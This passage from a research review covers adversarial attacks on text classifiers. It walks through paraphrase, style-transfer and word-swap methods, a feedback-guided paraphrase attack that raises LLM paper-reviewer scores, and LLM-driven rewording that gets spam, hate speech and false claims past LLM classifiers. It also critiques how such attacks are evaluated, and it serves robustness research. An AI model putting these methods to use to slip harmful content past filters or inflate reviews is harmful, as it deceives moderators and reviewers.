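| Whether one sentence follows from another | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Some of the successful attacks keep the meaning of the original sentence. The classifier got "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" right and "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" wrong. Others are less convincing because the paraphrase changes the meaning. One review called the characters "often very creatively constructed", and SCPN changed this to "often built from memory", which drops the praise the classifier was supposed to detect.

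When Iyyer and colleagues added paraphrases to the training data, the share of film-review sentences that paraphrasing caused the classifier to misclassify fell from 41.8% to 31.4%, and accuracy on the original test set barely changed. The training and test paraphrases used the same templates, though, so the retrained classifier might do worse against paraphrases built from other templates.

### From single paraphrases to rules

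Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also used back-translation, but they wanted to find general faults in a model as well as individual failures. Their method translates a sentence $x$ into Portuguese and French and back, which gives a set of paraphrases $x'$ with probabilities $P(x' \mid x)$. These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability across all of them. The method therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

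$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right).$$

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if $S$ is at least 0.0008, a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set using crowdworkers' judgements. A paraphrase can therefore be over a thousand times less likely than the original and still pass. The method submits paraphrases to the classifier under attack until one changes the prediction or the scores drop below the threshold.

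It then turns each success into candidate search-and-replace rules. If "Which color is it?" fools a model that answered "What color is it?" correctly, the candidates include "What → Which" and "What + noun → Which + noun". A filter keeps only rules for which at least 90% of the outputs count as equivalent to the original text. This removes "What → Which", which also produces questions like "Which is he doing?" A greedy algorithm then picks a small set of rules that together cause as many mistakes as possible, and a person decides which ones to accept.

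Ribeiro and colleagues tested models for sentiment analysis and for answering questions about images or text passages. Replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%. Ending a question with two question marks instead of one changed 3% of the passage model's correct answers to wrong ones.

They also asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write rules. On sentiment analysis, the experts' rules flipped 3.3% of correct predictions, while the automatic rules that the same experts accepted as equivalent flipped 10.9%. On questions about images, the figures were 3.0% and 14.2%. The experts rejected more than half of the automatic rules for image questions, so the method still needs a person to check its output.

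Most of these edits are close to word swaps. The adversarial examples for sentiment differed from the original by 9 characters on average, compared with 43 for those that crowdworkers wrote. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to translation models' tendency to keep a sentence's structure. A person can judge a rule once instead of judging every text it alters, but the judgement depends on the task. Changing "is" to "was" does no harm in a film review, but it could make a true news report about an ongoing investigation false.

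### Style transfer as an attack

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed the style of a sentence while trying to preserve its meaning. They used STRAP, an existing system built on the language model GPT-2, which paraphrases a sentence into a neutral style and then rewrites it in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry or song lyrics. The attack submits all five versions to the target classifier. If several fool it, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original. If none does, it generates new versions with a different random seed. The attack makes at most 50 queries, while TextFooler needs hundreds or thousands.

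The table gives success rates against three small language models, with SCPN against BERT for comparison:

| Task | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT | SCPN against BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| News topic (AG's News) | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 33.0% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that hate speech was harder because the classifiers rely on abusive words, which paraphrases tend to leave in place.

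The sentiment results look much weaker once people read the altered texts. Annotators found that only 49.5% of a sample of 200 had the same sentiment as the original. For SCPN the figure was 43%, well below the 77.1% that Iyyer and colleagues had measured. The two teams asked their annotators slightly different questions, but the gap may also be partly due to the classifiers they attacked. BERT is a better classifier than the LSTM in the earlier test, so it should more often change its label when the sentiment really changes. An attack that keeps trying until the label flips will therefore collect many texts that the classifier has labelled correctly.

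Even Qi and colleagues' example of a successful attack loses part of the original sentence's meaning. The sentence recommends a film about "hell houses", but none of the five rewrites mentions houses, and four refer instead to the "theatrical phenomenon" (or "phenomena") "of hell". The loss doesn't affect sentiment, but it would matter to a fact-checker.

### One rewrite, many rewrites, and feedback

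SCPN, the translation models and STRAP all needed special training. A general-purpose language model can produce similar paraphrases on request, in almost any style, and can handle much longer texts. Researchers have mostly stopped building special paraphrasers for these attacks, and the more important choice now is how to use the victim classifier's outputs.

The simplest option is to get one rewrite of a text and check whether the classifier's prediction changes, as Wu, Guo and Hooi do with restyled news articles. This measures how sensitive the classifier is to an ordinary change of wording, without searching for its weak points.

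A tester can also generate many rewrites and keep one that works, as Qi and colleagues do. Suppose that each rewrite has a 5% chance of fooling the victim, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Real rewrites aren't independent, and some sentences are much easier to attack than others. But the calculation shows why success rates mean little without the number of attempts, since a classifier that withstands 95% of individual rewrites can still fail on nearly every text when an attacker tries many rewrites of each.

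A guided search uses the victim classifier's earlier outputs to decide what to try next. TextFooler searches this way through word replacements, and TREPAT, a recent attack on misinformation classifiers, searches through rewrites from a language model. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) also describes a method that uses style transfer to give a search algorithm more versions of a text to choose from.

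### A guided search against AI reviewers

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) tests language models that review scientific papers. These models give a score instead of a class, so the attack tries to raise the score without changing what the paper claims. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, which are no longer the newest models. Each received a paper as a PDF and the instructions that one of five 2025 conferences gives to human reviewers.

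The attack rewrites only the abstract. In each round, it does the following:

1. A second language model, the attacker, writes eight paraphrases of the original abstract. After the first round, it also receives the previous paraphrases and their scores, with a request to write one that will score higher.
2. The attack discards any paraphrase $x'$ that fails either of two conditions, $\text{sim}(x, x') \geq 0.85$ and $\text{PPL}(x') \leq 1.2 \cdot \text{PPL}(x)$. The first sets a minimum similarity to the original abstract $x$. The second limits perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model and tends to be high for unnatural prose.
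3. It puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper and has the reviewer score the whole paper eight times. The average is the paraphrase's score.

After 32 rounds, or about 2,000 reviews, the attack returns the paraphrase with the highest score. For each conference, Kaneko ran it on 128 papers that the conference hadn't accepted and that the AI reviewers had scored below half of the maximum. The baseline generated the same number of paraphrases without feedback.

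| Conference (scale) | Original | Paraphrases without feedback | Search, Qwen 3 as attacker | Search, Sonnet 4 as attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 and 4.7 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 and 3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 and 6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 and 5.5 |

At the fifth conference, ACL, Sonnet 4 raised the average from 2.1 to 3.5 in one run and 3.8 in another. Kaneko gave it the full paper in one run and only the abstract in the other. It is unclear which setting worked better, because the higher scores are in the columns labeled as abstract-only runs, but Kaneko writes in the discussion that the full paper helped.

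Feedback clearly made a large difference, but some of the gain may be luck. Papers chosen for their low scores tend to do a bit better when the same model reviews them again, and the search picks the highest of about 250 noisy averages. A fairer test is to give the winning abstracts to a reviewer that the search didn't use. The average score across conferences then rose from 2.7 to between 3.2 and 3.8, compared with 4.2 to 4.5 for the reviewer that the search used. Paraphrases without feedback gained about 0.4 on average at the four conferences in the table, so the gains with a new reviewer range from hardly better than plain rewording to well above it.

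Three PhD students compared 64 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals, on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (the same meaning). Their averages were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for the paraphrases without feedback. They also found the prose about equally natural. This is good evidence that the search didn't ruin the abstracts, but it doesn't prove that the claims stayed the same. If nobody gave a 0, an average of 1.7 means that about three in ten abstracts were rated as partly different in meaning. Making a claim slightly bolder would be enough for that rating, and it might also raise the review score.

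The attack changed the tone of the reviews little, but the more a paper's score rose, the more the content of its review differed from the review of the original. The perplexity of the reviews also rose. Kaneko suggests monitoring perplexity to detect attacks, but the increase was slight, so it may not separate attacked papers from ordinary ones very well. Paraphrasing the abstract again before review removed part of the gain in score.

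### Language models against language-model classifiers

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, studied GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers that receive instructions but no task-specific training. An earlier attack used a language model to add typos, swap synonyms and paraphrase without feedback, and it fooled these classifiers on at most 1.15% of texts in any of the five datasets. When several language models worked together and learned whether each attempt had succeeded, the success rates were far higher:

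| Dataset | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-message spam | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| LIAR (short political statements) | 100.0% | 65.5% |

The attackers saw only the victim's label, not its score. They attacked only harmful or false texts that the classifier had caught. Modern classifiers can therefore resist careless rewording but still fail against rewording guided by feedback. The 100% success rate on LIAR is probably due as much to the victim as to the attack, since Llama-3-70B was less accurate on LIAR than on the other tasks, and a cruder attack that inserts instructions into the text also reached 100%.

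These rates also depend on which model judges whether an altered text is still similar to the original. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a simpler version of the attack, in which one model handled most of the steps, often produced much shorter texts with only fragments of the original, but the judge still gave them high similarity scores. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the judging, success against Llama-3-70B on LIAR fell from 100% to 60.9%. The stricter judge may not explain the whole drop, because the rewriting model changed too.

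### More freedom, less control

After a word substitution attack, a tester can list the changed words and check them one by one. A paraphrase may change nearly every word, so the tester has to compare the two texts as wholes. Automatic similarity scores can miss changes in meaning, because a paraphrase can drop a qualification or add a claim about someone's motive and still be about the same thing.

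Using the classifier's feedback makes an attack more likely to change the meaning of the text, unless the attack limits such changes. Kaneko also ran PAIR, an attack that refines its text using the classifier's answers but has no explicit limit on changes of meaning. The PhD students gave its abstracts only 0.5 to 0.7 out of 2 for preserving meaning, although the abstracts still read fairly naturally. Stricter limits prevent these changes, but they also rule out some legitimate rewordings, so the test finds fewer of the classifier's real weaknesses.

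The invented paraphrase about the buried report has the same problem on a small scale. In "The report was shocking, so officials made sure that nobody heard about it", the word "so" gives the officials a motive that is not in the original sentence. The paraphrase reads like a fair rewording, but the motive could be false even if the original was true.

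## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning and its label

A film critic wrote that Jagger, Stoppard and the director Michael Apted deliver "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The attack counts as a success, although many people would also read the altered text as negative.

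The main objection to published success rates is that many altered texts, like this one, no longer fit their original label, so the classifier's new prediction isn't an error.

### Tightening the limits

The motorbike example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by John Morris and colleagues, some of whom also built TextAttack. Earlier teams had asked people to judge their altered texts, with favorable results. For example, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the genetic attack, reports that people classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues thought "similar" was the wrong word, because people may call two texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

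They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In a separate test, people shown a mix of original film-review sentences and ones altered by TextFooler identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

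Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but has stricter limits. The cosine similarity must be at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, two values they chose using human ratings. A grammar checker called LanguageTool also rejects swaps that introduce errors. (They give TextFooler's own limit for words as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues' description has 0.7, so the "before" figures may come from a looser attack than the published one.)

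| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI (the same task) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

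Most of the drop comes from the limit on words. Without it, success on Yelp goes back up to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% without the limit on sentences and 5.8% without the grammar checker.

Some of the attacks that still succeed expose real errors by BERT. When TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommended buying the soundtrack instead, BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. Limits this strict also reject good swaps, so BERT's true failure rate may be higher than 5% to 15%.

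The experiment also helps show whether TextFooler or the genetic attack works better, which earlier results had left open. Under TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Under the stricter limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search is therefore slightly more successful, though it needs 40 to 160 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser limits.

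### Judging one swap at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG's News and Yelp. They thought that people comparing two long texts wouldn't look closely at the differences, so they showed crowdworkers one word swap at a time, highlighted in a short stretch of the text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share of swaps that passed was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

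An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if all of them are. If $q$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

A TextFooler attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% with two changes and just over 1% with three. Averaged over all successful attacks, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. These averages are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning.

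This estimate is a calculation that assumes the swaps in a text are independent. Nobody read the complete texts. Hauser and colleagues argue that the assumption overstates the share of valid attacks, partly because people become less forgiving as changes add up. But it could also understate that share if valid swaps cluster in texts that are easy to reword, because more texts would then have only valid swaps. In the extreme case where 24% of texts had only valid swaps and the rest had none, 24% of attacks would be valid instead of 4%. The true share is probably low, but the method is too rough to support a figure as precise as 96% invalid.

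Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous one, not with the original, a point that Jin and colleagues' paper leaves unclear. Much of the attack's success depends on this implementation detail. When Hauser's team made the attack compare each version with the original, at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG's News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

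### Training on random swaps

The attacks also tend to choose words that the classifier has hardly seen. On AG's News, the median word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement appeared 18 times. Hauser and colleagues therefore suspected that BERT mainly needed practice with such words. Their defence has two steps:

1. During training, it finds up to 40% of the words in each text that matter most to the classifier, replaces them with random neighbours among the word vectors, and adds the altered text to the training data with its original label.
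2. When the classifier receives a new text, the defence makes eight versions with 40% of the words replaced at random, ignoring common function words. It adds up the classifier's scores for the eight versions and picks the class with the highest total.

For this test, all four attacks had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between swapped words. That alone cut BERT-ATTACK's success on AG's News from 79.43% to 20.72%. TextFooler already had this limit, so the defence had more to do:

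| Dataset | TextFooler, no defence | After step 1 | After both steps | Accuracy on unaltered texts, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG's News | 84.99% | 52.37% | 3.93% | 94.57% and 93.84% |
| Yelp | 90.47% | 29.79% | 4.37% | 97.31% and 96.59% |

PWWS and BERT-ATTACK also ended up below 5%. Step 1 took only five and a half hours of training on AG's News, while a full version of adversarial training took 160 hours. The slower method protected BERT better there, though, and TextFooler's success rate was 34.54%.

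The results after both steps need more caution because the attacks targeted the classifier without step 2, which was then applied to the texts that had fooled the classifier. An attacker who could query the whole system would search for texts that still fool it after step 2. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such a search to be difficult, because random replacements make it harder to tell which words matter.

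The defence is also in some tension with the objection, because it counts as working when the classifier returns to the original label, but by Hauser and colleagues' own estimate most of these texts have lost their original meaning. That test makes sense for AG's News, where the label is a topic and a garbled football story is still about football, but less sense for Yelp, where a bad swap can turn praise into a complaint.

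### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

Word substitution attacks are often called "synonym substitution attacks". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked whether the substitutes are synonyms using WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But the PWWS attack combines the lists for all senses of "recommend", so it can also substitute "urge", which WordNet lists under the sense of pushing for something.

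Of 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG's News texts, only 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense of the word, while 75.4% used one for the wrong sense. Most of the rest changed the form of the word, such as its tense. The 20.2% is not far from the 13% of PWWS swaps that Hauser's crowdworkers accepted, which is reassuring because the two figures come from such different methods.

The other sources of replacements did worse. Counter-fitted word vectors gave an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense among their top 30 candidates for a word. BERT's top 30 contained an average of 0.14 when its input included the original word and 0.08 when the word was hidden. BERT also suggested an antonym for roughly one word in ten or fifteen.

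These last figures probably make the attacks look worse than they are. Chiang and Lee count a candidate as a synonym only if WordNet lists it, and WordNet omits many harmless replacements. They acknowledge that nobody rated the 27 or more candidates per word that fell into their "others" category. Candidates must also pass the attack's filters before they reach the final text. People accepted 24% of the swaps that TextFooler made, far more than you would expect if only one candidate in 130 were usable.

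### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 adults to judge the complete altered texts. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five originals, labeled the sentiment of each, and said whether a computer had altered it.

Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28% of the texts had changed class, but people also got 11% of the originals "wrong", so the attacks are responsible for about 17 percentage points. The attacks also differed a lot. The table compares the four that both teams studied:

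| Attack | Single swaps that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts that kept their label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Texts that readers thought a computer had altered (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

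The order is the same in the first two columns, but the values are very different. Most of TextFooler's swaps change the meaning, yet readers labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals, because a swap can change what a film review says without changing whether the reviewer liked the film. So the finding that 96% of attacks don't preserve meaning doesn't imply that 96% of the classifier's changed predictions are correct.

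Readers suspected BAE's texts least often of the four, but gave the original label to barely more than half of them, about what guessing would produce. BERT's replacements fit the sentence even when they reverse its sentiment.

The participants knew that some of the texts came from a computer, which probably made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed. Even so, they suspected 60% of the altered texts and only 21% of the originals. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them how many words the attack had changed, they identified 52% of those words.

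Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors didn't make readers suspicious, but they may have read their table the wrong way round. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, and readers suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" column and 73.0% in the "no" column. If the columns follow the questionnaire's wording, bad grammar made readers much more suspicious.

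The texts in this study were all reviews of at most 50 words, so the results may not carry over to news articles. Some newer work uses a language model as the reader. *LBA* (2026) had GPT-4o classify film-review sentences. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the originals correctly, but apparently gave the original label to only 61% to 66% of the texts altered by five recent attacks. These figures don't show how many of the altered texts no longer fit their original label, because the same edits might fool GPT-4o too.

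### Why similarity scores miss the change

The attacks' own filters let these texts through. The usual filter compares the sentence encoder's vectors for the two texts, $u$ and $v$, by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}.$$

Suppose that the encoder simply averages the vectors of the $n$ words in a text, that all these vectors have length 1, and that different words have unrelated vectors (at right angles to each other). If an attack replaces one word with a completely unrelated one, the other $n-1$ words still match, so the similarity is

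$$\frac{n-1}{n} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

When one word is swapped, the similarity score is 0.90 for a 10-word text, 0.98 for a 50-word text and 0.999 for an 885-word article. A score of 0.98 is just enough to pass TFAdjusted's strict limit. Changing "will" to "won't" affects the score no more than any other single swap, although it can reverse the article's main claim.

Real encoders are more sophisticated than this, but Chiang and Lee found the same pattern. They replaced words in AG's News texts in different ways and measured the similarity to the originals with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Swapping in antonyms gave about the same similarity as swapping in synonyms. After ten swaps with random common words, the similarity was still roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their similarity threshold at 0.85 or lower. These figures come from comparing only the 15 words around each swap, as TextFooler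 and BAE do. Comparing whole texts gave higher scores.

Comparing individual words filters out antonyms better, at least with counter-fitted vectors, but different forms of the same word often score higher than true synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore favours swaps like "film" to "films". The grammar checker, LanguageTool, doesn't catch all the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it found only 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's texts are therefore often less grammatical than the checker's results suggest.

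BODEGA's semantic score uses BLEURT, a BERT model trained to predict how people would rate a machine translation against a reference translation. BLEURT processes both texts together, so it can compare "now" in one directly with "not" in the other. That should make it more sensitive to such a change than comparing two separate vectors, but it still gives one number for the whole comparison. Averaging sentence scores across a long article can also hide the change. If 39 sentences score 1.0 and the one with the reversed claim scores 0.4, the average is 0.985.

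A search also makes a filter's mistakes more common, because the search tries hundreds of edits and keeps one that passes the filter and changes the prediction. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the filters directly by looking for texts whose meaning has changed but whose similarity score stays high. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) used human annotators because automatic scores had agreed poorly with people's judgements at InCrediblAE, a competition on attacking misinformation classifiers.

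### What a real attacker needs

All this criticism assumes that a good attack preserves meaning and looks natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reply that people who attack real filters have other goals. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs the target to feel insulted, and clumsy spelling doesn't prevent that. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) cites spammers' long-standing habit of misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and recommends that security researchers base their definition of an adversarial example on at least one real system.

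Chen and colleagues collected security tasks under the name Advbench and wrote a simple attack from rules of thumb, modelled on what real attackers do. They report that it did better than the published attacks, including at preserving the harmful message, and that a leading defence couldn't stop it. Researchers who test only subtle synonym swaps may therefore miss the attacks that filters actually face.

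This is a good reply to complaints about grammar and imperfect synonyms, but it doesn't defend attacks that change the label, because an insult that is no longer insulting is useless to the attacker too. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of standard to 940,000 texts from more than 20 attacks on toxicity filters. It required each text to still be toxic, as well as reasonably grammatical and natural, and many failed.

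How clumsy an attacker's changes can be also depends on the reader. Someone downloading a pirated book knows that the uploader altered the file and doesn't mind, whereas the target of a phishing email may notice odd wording and delete it. Fake news is closer to the phishing email because it has to be believable. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack inserted names such as "Donald Hobo", which few readers would take seriously.

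Later work hasn't fully adopted Chen and colleagues' standard. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests its attack on Advbench's tasks, including disinformation, but measures the quality of the altered texts by sentence similarity, fluency and the number of new grammar errors. None of these scores measures whether a piece of disinformation still makes the same false claim.

### Meaning, label and factual claims

A change that preserves a text's meaning, label or factual claims doesn't always preserve the other two. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which preserves the meaning of a question but changes its correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

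For news, suppose that a mayor plans to close one hospital, and someone writes "The heartless mayor will close three hospitals." Here are four ways to alter the sentence:

| Text | Same factual claim? | True or false | Loaded language, a propaganda technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The heartless mayor will close three hospitals (original) | – | False | Yes |
| The heartless mayor will shut three hospitals | Yes | False | Yes |
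| The mayor will close three hospitals | Yes | False | No |
| The heartless mayor will close two hospitals | No | False | Yes |
| The heartless mayor will close one hospital | No | True | Yes |

Only "shut" keeps all three. Removing "heartless" changes the meaning, since the writer no longer condemns the mayor, so a strict judge of meaning would reject the edit. It is still a fair test for a fake news detector, because the sentence is just as false as before, but not for a propaganda detector, because the loaded word was the reason for the label. Przybyła and colleagues include both fact-checking and propaganda detection in BODEGA, and a similarity score doesn't show that the same edit is harmless in one task and changes the correct answer in the other.

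The version with two hospitals shows why a test of fake news detection must preserve the claim as well as the label. The label is still "false", but confirming that requires checking the mayor's plans again. A fact-checker's verdict applies to the claim that was checked, so it still holds if an attack leaves the claim unchanged. An attack that changes claims can produce thousands of new ones that nobody will check.

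Despite Chen and colleagues' argument, a tester still has to know the correct label to say that the classifier got it wrong. A propagandist who wants people to dislike the mayor might be happy with two hospitals instead of three, but that doesn't establish the correct label for the altered text.

Whole articles are harder to judge because they make many claims, and the "fake" label may depend on only one of them. An attack can change a dozen background details without affecting the label, or correct the one false figure and make the article true. To tell these cases apart, raters need to know which claim the fact-checkers rejected and check whether the altered article still makes it, not just whether the two articles mean roughly the same thing.

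## Small edits against misinformation classifiers

In 2021, *All Your Fake Detector are Belong to Us* (Ali, Khan and colleagues) and *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (Koenders, Filla and colleagues) tested attacks on fake news detectors built on neural networks. There were several similar studies, and nearly every one used its own dataset, classifier and attack. A higher success rate in one study could therefore be due to a weaker detector, a stronger attack or easier texts. Nobody could conclude which detectors were more robust, or whether fake news was easier to attack than propaganda. Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA to test different attacks on the same texts and classifiers.

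### Four tasks, four victims

| Task | Input to the victim classifier | What counts as non-credible | Texts attacked | Non-credible share of the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | The article comes from a strongly left-wing or right-wing site | 400 | 50% |
| Propaganda | One sentence | The sentence uses at least one of 14 propaganda techniques | 416 | 29% |
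| Fact checking | A FEVER claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 405 | 51% |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and the replies to it | The first post spreads a rumour | 415 | 33% |

Only the fact-checking labels depend on whether a claim is true. The hyperpartisan labels come from journalists' ratings of whole websites, so they have the same weakness as the labels in LUN. In the rumour dataset, a rumour is a story without a reliable source, and it may turn out to be true. All the attacked threads are about the 2015 shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, while the training threads are about five other events.

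The attacker may change any part of the input. In the fact-checking task, this includes the evidence as well as the claim, and in the rumour task it includes other people's replies. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that vandals do edit Wikipedia and that anyone can reply from an anonymous account. It still seems to give the attacker more control than is realistic, since most people who post a false claim can't change the evidence that a platform checks it against. It can also make the test results misleading. If an attack changes the evidence so much that it no longer refutes the claim, the classifier should change its answer, but the test may count that change as a successful attack.

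The victims are a BiLSTM with about a million parameters, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a family of open language models that Google released in 2024. Przybyła and colleagues trained each victim for each task. Both Gemma models reached an F1 score of 0.97 on fact checking, but no victim scored above 0.78 on any other task, and the BiLSTM scored only 0.49 on propaganda. The attacker has grey-box access and can make unlimited queries.

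Seven of the eight attacks were described earlier: DeepWordBug, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-ATTACK, BAE, the genetic attack and SCPN. The eighth, SememePSO, swaps words using a population of altered texts, much as the genetic attack does.

### How the score works

The BODEGA score for one attacked text $x$ and its altered version $x^*$ is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x^*) = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}.$$

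Con is 1 if the victim's prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Sem is the similarity in meaning according to BLEURT. Char is the similarity in spelling:

$$\text{Char} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x^*)}{\max(|x|, |x^*|)}.$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in characters and lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

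The invented TextFooler attack from earlier changed "Officials quietly buried the shocking report" (44 characters) to "Officials quietly concealed the startling report" (48 characters). Changing "buried" to "concealed" takes 7 edits and "shocking" to "startling" takes 5, so Char is $1 - 12/48 = 0.75$. If the pair's BLEURT score were 0.80, the attack would score $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. If the classifier's answer had not changed, the score would be 0. An attack method's overall score is the average over all the attacked texts, including the failures.

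Most tests set a minimum similarity and then count how many predictions change. The TFAdjusted results show how much that count depends on the minimum chosen. Przybyła and colleagues see no good way to choose one for credibility, because nobody knows how many words you can swap in a news story before it stops being credible. Their score instead includes the degree of similarity, so a slightly worse edit gets a slightly lower score. The drawback is that an attack that changes every prediction with mediocre edits and one that changes half of them with nearly invisible edits can both average 0.5, so you need the score's three components to tell them apart.

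The character term makes sense for typos and look-alike letters, which barely alter how a text looks, but it also penalizes any extensive rewrite, however faithful. Suppose an attack turns "The bridge is closed. The school is open." into "The school is open. The bridge is closed." BODEGA pairs up similar sentences before comparing their meanings, so Sem should be close to 1. But the change takes 20 character edits in a 41-character text, so Char is 0.51 and the score can't be higher than that, even though every word is still there. A rewrite half as long as the original can't score above 0.5 either. BODEGA is a reasonable way to compare two word substitution attacks, but a low score for a restyled article doesn't mean that the restyling distorted it.

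### Which attack did best

These are the results of the untargeted attacks, averaged over the four victims. Each cell gives the BODEGA score, the share of texts whose prediction changed, and the average number of queries per text:

| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56; 90%; 910 | 0.46; 72%; 76 | 0.57; 83%; 153 | 0.25; 62%; 860 |
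| Genetic attack | 0.38; 81%; 1,741 | 0.49; 84%; 887 | 0.52; 77%; 846 | 0.24; 53%; 2,605 |
| PWWS | 0.37; 79%; 2,052 | 0.46; 74%; 132 | 0.48; 69%; 226 | 0.21; 46%; 1,107 |
| TextFooler | 0.34; 77%; 793 | 0.41; 72%; 62 | 0.46; 70%; 110 | 0.18; 46%; 654 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25; 33%; 391 | 0.20; 26%; 27 | 0.26; 31%; 54 | 0.13; 19%; 236 |
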